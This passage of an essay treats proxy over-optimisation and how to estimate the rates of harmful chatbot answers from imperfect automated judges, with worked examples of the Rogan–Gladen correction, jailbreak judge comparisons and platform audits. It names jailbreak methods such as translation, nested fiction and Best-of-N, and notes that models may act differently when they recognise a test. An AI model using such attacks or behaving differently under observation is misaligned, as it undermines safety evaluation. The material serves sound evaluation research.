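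Philosophers have asked whether using a simplified measure is itself the mistake. C. Thi Nguyen argues that simple metrics distort the values of the people who adopt them, a process Nguyen calls value capture. Neth agrees in *Against Proxy Optimization* that something goes wrong, but doesn't think distortion rules out simplified measures, because they can be worth using when true value is too complicated to measure. Neth instead asks when maximising the measure leads to bad outcomes.

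Neth starts from a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in which the world has several features, each of which takes resources to increase, and the proxy includes only some of them. They proved that when the proxy reaches its maximum, every feature it leaves out is at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, reducing it would free resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

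Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concluded that over-optimisation is bound to occur under a plausible condition, but Neth shows that the outcome depends on the starting point. Suppose true value is happiness x plus beauty y, neither of which can be negative, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y to at most 20. The best outcome is about 3.32 of each, a total of 6.64. Maximising happiness alone gives about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which is an improvement if the starting total was below 4.25 and a loss if it was above.

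| Starting point | Starting value | Value after maximising happiness alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of each | 6 | 4.25 |
| 2 of each | 4 | 4.25 |

Maximising the proxy does harm from the better starting point and helps slightly from the worse one. Neth's condition for harm, Actual Balance, is that the present state contains some of a feature the proxy doesn't measure, and that losing all of it would make things worse than they are now, whatever else improved. This condition plausibly holds for many safety scores. For instance, a toxicity score doesn't measure whether a model can write about minority groups, and Welbl and colleagues' original models could do so better than their final ones.

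In this example, maximising true value instead of happiness gains 2.4, so measuring beauty is worthwhile if the resources it takes are worth less than that. If they are worth more, using the flawed proxy may be the sensible choice.

The theorem has limits as an argument about AI systems. It describes the end state of optimisation but doesn't show how soon the harm begins. It also assumes that every feature uses up resources, whereas correcting a wrong dose in a medical answer makes the answer both safer and more useful. Such improvements will presumably run out, and a system that keeps maximising will then have to trade one feature for another.

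Neth concludes that proxies may be acceptable if people don't optimise them too hard, and suggests stopping when true value starts to fall. Gao and colleagues' curves support this, since the same imperfect proxies improved the model early in training before damaging it later. But Neth also accepts that a proxy can make things worse immediately, and that people often can't tell whether true value is rising or falling. A developer who can't tell won't know when to stop, and may do better to use the score to choose which cases a person should examine than to use it as a reward in training.

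## Estimating how often the behaviour occurs from imperfect scores

To tell whether a chatbot is becoming safer, its developer needs to know how often it gives harmful answers. There are far too many answers for people to read, so an automated judge counts the harmful ones, and its mistakes affect the published figure. In tests with jailbreaks, that figure is usually the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the judge labels the attack successful.

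Suppose a judge has a sensitivity (recall) of 0.80 and a specificity (one minus the false positive rate) of 0.95. If 10 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are harmful, the judge flags 8 of them, along with about 50 of the 990 harmless ones. The observed rate is 5.75%, nearly six times the true rate of 1%.

| True rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 5.75% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 20.0% |
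| 50% | 42.5% |

This judge overstates rates below 20% and understates rates above it. At 20%, it misses 40 harmful answers and wrongly flags 40 harmless ones in every 1,000 answers, so the errors cancel. Improvements also look smaller than they are. A developer who cuts harmful answers from 1% to 0.1% would see the observed rate fall only from 5.75% to 5.08%.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the judge's error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges:

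1. A share θ of the answers is harmful. The judge flags sensitivity × θ of all answers correctly.
2. A share 1 − θ is harmless. The judge flags (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ) of all answers by mistake.
3. The observed rate is the sum of the two, which rearranges to (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity).
4. Solving for θ gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

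With the judge above, an observed rate of 12% means a true rate of 0.07/0.75, or about 9.3%. An observed rate of 5% means a true rate of zero, because a model with no harmful answers would get 5% from false flags alone. An observed rate of 3% gives −2.7%, which is impossible. This can happen by chance or because the judge's specificity is higher than the developer thinks.

Researchers often replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this when it used GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from different peer reviews were similar, setting the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%. This makes the estimates too high on average. If the true rate is zero, the formula gives small positive estimates in some samples and small negative ones in others, and these errors average out. Replacing the negative estimates with zero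 leaves only the positive errors. In simulations of antibody surveys, *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found this overestimate when the true rate was 5% or less and specificity was 0.95 or less. Safety tests of well-behaved models often meet both conditions.

The larger problem is that sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. Suppose the developer tested the judge on 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers, and it correctly classified 80 of the harmful ones and 95 of the harmless ones. The 95% range for specificity is then 0.887 to 0.984. If the observed rate is 12%, the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 13% because of that uncertainty alone. Uncertainty about sensitivity matters much less here, moving the estimate only between 8.5% and 10.6%. When harm is rare, developers should therefore spend most of their labelling budget on harmless answers. Measuring a specificity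 of about 0.95 to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,800 harmless answers.

A judge with low sensitivity can make defects look much rarer than they are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge for AI agents that carry out transactions for customers, and found that the judge caught about a fifth of the defects. If such a judge reports defects in 10% of cases, the true rate could be between 29% and 56%, depending on its specificity. The paper gives this range only as an order of magnitude, because the one-in-five figure counts patterns of defect, not individual replies.

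The paper also argues that, without independent human labels, a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate. That is right if the judge might be unable to detect the defect, because it would then report zero whatever the true rate was. If people have established that the judge detects 20% of cases with the defect, finding none in 1,000 cases limits the true rate to about 1.5%.

### One judge, two models

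A developer who measures a judge's errors on one model and reuses the numbers for the next assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both models, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the assumption fails. Two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the observed rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures determine the sensitivities and specificities in the table. The last two rows show what happens if a developer corrects both observed rates with error rates measured on only one model.

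| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Observed rate | 46% | 60% |
| Corrected with the error rates for A | 50% | 73% |
| Corrected with the error rates for B | 27% | 50% |

The two models are equally safe, but B looks 14 points worse than A without any correction and 23 points worse with a correction taken from the other model.

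Real judges make uneven errors across models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which two judges often classified Claude 2.1's unusually phrased safe answers as harmful, a mistake that was rare on other models. They recommend publishing a judge's performance separately for each model and attack type.

One way round the problem is to have people label a random sample of each new model's own answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes one such method, called PPI++. Suppose people find that 8% of 400 sampled answers are harmful, while the judge flags 11% of those 400 and 12% of the model's full set of 10,000. The sample probably contained slightly fewer harmful answers than average, so the method adds a fraction λ of the one-point difference to the human figure. It chooses λ to minimise random error, so λ is near zero when the judge adds little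 information. The drawback is that every new model needs a new round of human labelling.

### How much judges disagree

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time, and graded the answers in three ways. Keyword matching counted an answer as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrase. A fine-tuned classifier gave each answer a risk score. A Qwen3 language model graded each answer against written criteria for how specific and convincing it was. The table gives the average success rate of three attacks.

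| Attack | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3 with criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages such as Zulu | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fictional scenes (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks on two of the measures and last on the third. The classifier scored translation much higher than Qwen3 did and fiction much lower, so neither grader is simply stricter than the other.

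Disagreement alone doesn't show which grader is wrong, since they may define success differently. For translation, Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These answers give the attacker nothing beyond their own question, but keyword matching counts them as successful attacks because they contain no refusal.

Human labels can show which judges are wrong. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared four judges with the majority vote of three annotators on 596 answers. The annotators found about 45% of the answers harmful. The last column shows the rate of harmful answers each judge would have reported, calculated here from Gao's precision and recall.

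| Judge | Precision | Recall | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The three language models in the table are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so stronger judges may well do better. Correcting the observed rate from the worst of them, Qwen2.5-3B, would not give a useful estimate. Its sensitivity + specificity − 1 is only about 0.05, so a change of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by about 19 points.

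Gao suggests a simpler correction for judges that flag too much, which is to multiply the observed rate by the judge's precision. It works well for the HarmBench classifier on these 596 answers, giving 44%. It works less well on a safer model, because precision falls when harm is rarer. If only 5% of a model's answers were harmful and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, the observed rate would be 20%. Gao's correction would give 17%, while the Rogan–Gladen formula would give the correct 5%.

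A judge can also estimate the overall rate fairly accurately while misclassifying many answers, because missed jailbreaks and false flags partly cancel out. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judging methods on two datasets. In one dataset, 73 of the 330 answers (22%) were successful jailbreaks. A judge using the prompt from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, had an accuracy of 85.5% and a precision of 64.7%. Those figures imply that it missed 18 successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 30 failed ones, for an observed rate of 26%. On a model with a true rate of 2%, the same error rates would produce an observed rate of 13%.

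The best method in Mu's comparison, JADES, breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. Its scores matched human judgments on 92% of one dataset and 95% of the other. The JADES paper introduced one of those datasets, which might have given the method an advantage there, but it also came first on the other, which came from a rival team.

### Useless answers and contested ones

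Part of the disagreement comes from answers that sound harmful but wouldn't help anyone. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built around such answers. It defines an answer as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for carrying it out. For each harmful request, the benchmark includes four harmful answers and eight others: three that are safe, three on unrelated topics, one that repeats the request and one that agrees to help but stops there.

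A judge gets half a point for a request if it scores every harmful answer above every safe one. If it does, it gets another half point for also scoring every harmful answer above every irrelevant or useless one, or a quarter point if its lowest score for a harmful answer ties with its highest score for an irrelevant or useless one.

| Method | Average points per request |
|---|---|
| Word overlap with a sample harmful answer (ROUGE) | 0.823 |
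| GPT-4o with the StrongREJECT instructions | 0.750 |
| GPT-4o with the JailbreakBench instructions | 0.730 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.436 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.392 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.005 or less |

The language models' main weakness was scoring answers that agreed to a request but didn't fulfil it, such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide after it. Under the JailbreakBench instructions, the judge should count such answers as harmless, but it gave them an average score of 0.961 on a scale from 0 to 1.

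Surprisingly, counting shared words beat every existing AI judge, but the benchmark suits that method. The winning version of ROUGE measures how many of the sample answer's words appear in the answer being judged, so a one-sentence promise to help will nearly always score low. The method also needs a harmful sample answer for every request, which nobody has for live traffic. The scoring is also harsh on yes-or-no judges, which score zero for a request if they miss any of its four harmful answers. A judge that catches 90% of harmful answers independently would score zero on about a third of the requests. Because the benchmark rewards only correct ranking, a high score doesn't guarantee that a judge's threshold will produce the right rate.

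Yang and colleagues also trained their own judge on 300 examples, partly using ROUGE scores as labels. It scored 0.896, so language models can learn to discount empty agreement.

The largest of these comparisons with human labels is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026). The team attacked four open models with five methods, using 100 requests from HarmBench. People rated 6,642 of the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. Four judges then graded a selection of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful. Their average accuracy was only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Changing the threshold would not have helped much. On answers from one Llama model, the AUROC of a judge called JailJudge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

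These results seem to contradict Gao's and Mu's, in which the HarmBench classifier was right about 90% and 88% of the time. The likely explanation is that Schwinn and colleagues asked people to label only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, because labelling the rest would have used up the budget on obvious refusals. Every harmless answer in the set was therefore one that the first judge had wrongly flagged. The near-chance accuracy applies only to this set, and the study can't show how many harmful answers the first judge missed. The study also reports that people rated 1,437 of the 6,642 answers as harmful but calls this 78% of the total, when it would be 22%.

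Disputed cases can still change which attack looks strongest. The Best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each request, which gives the judge many chances to mistake a failure for a success. In one of the team's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack, but the lowest after the team multiplied each rate by the judge's precision for that attack.

### One attempt, many attempts and long conversations

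The success rate also depends on how many times each request is sent. When Nguyen and colleagues sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 once each, with no jailbreak, the success rate was 0% by all three graders. When they sent each request 100 times and counted it as a success if any answer passed, the rate was 100% by keyword matching and 50% by Qwen3.

The model was the same in both tests, but small chances add up over repeated attempts, as they do over the segments of a long text. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 63%. The judge's false positives add up too. If it grades all 100 answers to each request and wrongly flags 0.7% of harmless ones, about half of the requests will count as successes even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

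Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison with this flaw. It reported a success rate of 89% for a new method and 31% for an established one, but it allowed the new method 392 answers per request and the established one only one. In their own test, they sent each harmful request to a Llama 2 model 50 times, with no jailbreak and a setting that makes answers more random. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same requests had reached 88%, though with a different judge.

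It is fair to use a single attempt to test what an ordinary user will see and many attempts to test what a persistent attacker can get. A comparison is misleading only when the two sides get different numbers of attempts.

The form of the conversation also matters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares two open models with OpenAI's o4-mini on two sets of prompts for disallowed content. On the standard set, the open models were generally within one or two points of o4-mini. On a newer set of harder conversations, many with several turns, they tended to do significantly better. A developer who used only the standard set would have concluded that the three models were about equally safe. The ranking also varied by subject. On violent crime in the newer set, the smaller open model did worse than o4-mini, though still better than GPT-4o. The newer conversations are longer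 and less straightforward, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the change comes from length.

OpenAI introduced the harder set because models were getting nearly perfect scores on the old one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes further tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which a simulated user reacts to the model's replies, so each conversation can develop differently. The published figure is the share of the model's messages that comply with the policy, which can be much higher than the share of conversations that are safe. For example, if a model gives 20 replies in a conversation and one is dangerous, 95% of its messages comply, but the conversation is unsafe.

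OpenAI warns that error rates on its hard tests don't represent normal traffic. So for GPT-5.4 Thinking, it also took recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with the harassment policy, which leaves about 466 violations per million. At rates this low, the estimate depends almost entirely on the labeller's specificity. A labeller that wrongly flags one in 2,000 harmless outputs would produce an estimate of 500 violations per million for a model that had none. OpenAI uses these estimates mainly to detect large changes for the worse, which is safer than treating them as exact rates because a constant labelling error affects the old and new models alike.

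Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so some of the studies that Ulurmak and Kurban survey compare a model's behaviour with and without monitoring.

### Looking for misses among unflagged items

On a live platform, as in a cascade, reviewing only flagged items gives no evidence about missed violations. The operator has to sample unflagged items to estimate how many violations the system missed.

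Suppose a platform handles a million items in a week and flags 2,000 of them, of which reviewers confirm 1,500 as violations. Reviewers also check a random 1,000 of the 998,000 unflagged items and find 2 violations. At that rate of 0.2%, the platform missed about 2,000 violations, so it caught an estimated 1,500 out of 3,500, or 43%.

But two violations are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% range for the rate runs from 0.024% to 0.72%. At the low end, a sample would contain two or more violations only 2.5% of the time, and at the high end it would contain two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. That range implies between about 240 and 7,200 misses and a catch rate between 17% and 86%, which is too wide to show whether the detector is excellent or very poor.

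| Sample of unflagged items | Violations found | Likely number of misses | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 to 3,700 | 29% to 100% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 240 to 7,200 | 17% to 86% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 1,200 to 3,100 | 33% to 55% |

Even if a sample contains no violations, the detector may still miss most violations. Reducing this uncertainty requires reading ten times as many items, which is a lot of work for a harm that occurs in one item in 500.

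The operator can get a more precise estimate from the same number of reviews by sampling suspicious items at a higher rate. Suppose 48,000 of the unflagged items scored just below the threshold and the other 950,000 scored much lower, and reviewers read 500 from each group. If they find 15 violations in the first group, the rate is 3%, which gives a fairly precise estimate of 1,440 misses. Each violation they find in the second group represents 1,900 items, so a single one more than doubles the estimated total. This sampling works well if most misses are near the threshold, but badly for harm that the detector doesn't recognise at all, such as the photograph in the Raine complaint that scored 0%.

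Labelling with a language model allows a much larger sample, but it also brings back the model's errors. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that when violations are rare, the model's false positive rate matters far more than its recall. If the true rate is 0.2% and the model catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 1% of harmless items, the estimate will be about 1.2%, six times the true rate. A platform with 2,000 misses would estimate nearly 12,000.

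The Rogan–Gladen formula can remove this error if the operator knows the labeller's error rates for the content in the sample. According to the paper, these rates may differ for risky or widely seen items, which can be harder to judge. Error rates measured on easy examples would then give the wrong correction.

### Proactive rates and prevalence

Large platforms often publish a proactive detection rate, which is the share of the violating content they acted on that their own systems found before any user reported it. The rate leaves out content that nobody found, so a rate of 98% doesn't mean the platform catches nearly everything.

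In the example above, suppose the true number of misses is 2,000, and the platform removes the 1,500 violations it found plus any that users report. The table compares a week with 30 valid user reports to a week with 500.

| Valid user reports | Proactive rate | Violations removed | Violations left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 98% | 1,530 of 3,500 (44%) | 1,970 |
| 500 | 75% | 2,000 of 3,500 (57%) | 1,500 |

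The week with the higher proactive rate is the one in which more violations stayed up. A platform could raise the rate further by making its report button harder to find. The rate shows how much the platform depends on victims and bystanders to find the content it removes, not what share of all violations it catches.

Prevalence is the share of all content, or of all views, that breaks the policy. Estimating it requires a random sample that includes content nobody has flagged or reported, so the estimate can reflect violations that the proactive rate leaves out. In both weeks of the example, 0.35% of new items break the policy. After removals, the share is about 0.20% in the first week and 0.15% in the second.

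Counting views instead of items can greatly change the result. A hundred violating posts that nobody opens add nothing to prevalence measured by views, while one that spreads widely may account for most of it. Views are the better measure of how many people encounter the content, but a poor measure of private threats, which may have only one viewer.

Low prevalence also does not prove that the detector is good. If users rarely post violations, prevalence will be low even if the system catches none of them. Prevalence can also fall just because the platform gains a lot of harmless content. An operator needs prevalence to know how much harm remains, and a sample of unflagged items to know how much of it the detector misses.

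### An audit with two labels for each item

All these estimates measure the rate of whatever the reviewers label. If the reviewers apply the same proxy label that the classifier learned from, even a perfect correction will give the rate of the proxy, which may differ from the rate of the behaviour. To check whether the two rates differ, an audit has to label the same items for both the proxy and the behaviour.

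For the chat platform and its policy on threats, such an audit could work like this:

1. Write down what counts as the behaviour, separately from the policy's wording.
2. Draw a random sample from all messages, including unflagged ones. If some groups are more likely to be in the sample, record each message's chance of selection so that the results can be weighted.
3. Save each message's score, the threshold, the classifier's version and what the system finally did.
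4. Have one group of annotators read the text alone and record whether it breaks the policy. This is the proxy label.
5. Have a second group, which sees neither the score nor the first label, read the surrounding conversation and any later reports, and record whether one person was really intimidating another.
6. Have several people label some of the messages independently, to measure how reliable each label is.

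The table shows invented results for 400 messages, ignoring weights for simplicity.

| Proxy label | Behaviour | Messages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Intimidation | 60 | 54 |
| Threat | None | 40 | 36 |
| No threat | Intimidation | 40 | 4 |
| No threat | None | 260 | 6 |

The classifier performs well against the proxy label, flagging 90 of 100 threats and 10 of 300 other messages. It is much less accurate at detecting the behaviour itself, flagging only 58 of 100 cases of intimidation and 42 of 300 harmless messages. Explaining this difference requires both labels. The classifier reproduces its training label accurately, but that label misses veiled threats and includes jokes between friends.

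This doesn't show in the overall rates. The classifier flags 25% of the messages, annotators label 25% as threats, and 25% are actually intimidation. Suppose that, a few months later, people have learned to make threats without obvious words, and the 40 veiled threats in a sample of 400 become 120, replacing harmless messages. Intimidation has risen from 25% to 45%, but the classifier flags only 26.5%, and annotators still label 25% as threats.

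The paired labels also show whether a good AUROC for the proxy carries over to the behaviour, and they supply the sensitivity and specificity for a Rogan–Gladen correction that estimates how often the behaviour itself occurs. Those error rates hold only while the mix of messages stays similar. In the example, the classifier's sensitivity to intimidation falls from 58% to 37% as veiled threats become more common, even though the classifier treats each kind of message as before. The operator therefore has to repeat the audit, at least on a smaller scale, whenever the classifier or its users change.

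Labelling the behaviour takes the most work because reading a whole conversation takes longer than reading one message. Some questions can't be settled even with the whole conversation, so labellers should be able to answer "can't tell", and the operator should publish how often they do. If 25% of messages are clear cases of intimidation and 10% are undecidable, the estimate should be a range from 25% to 35%.
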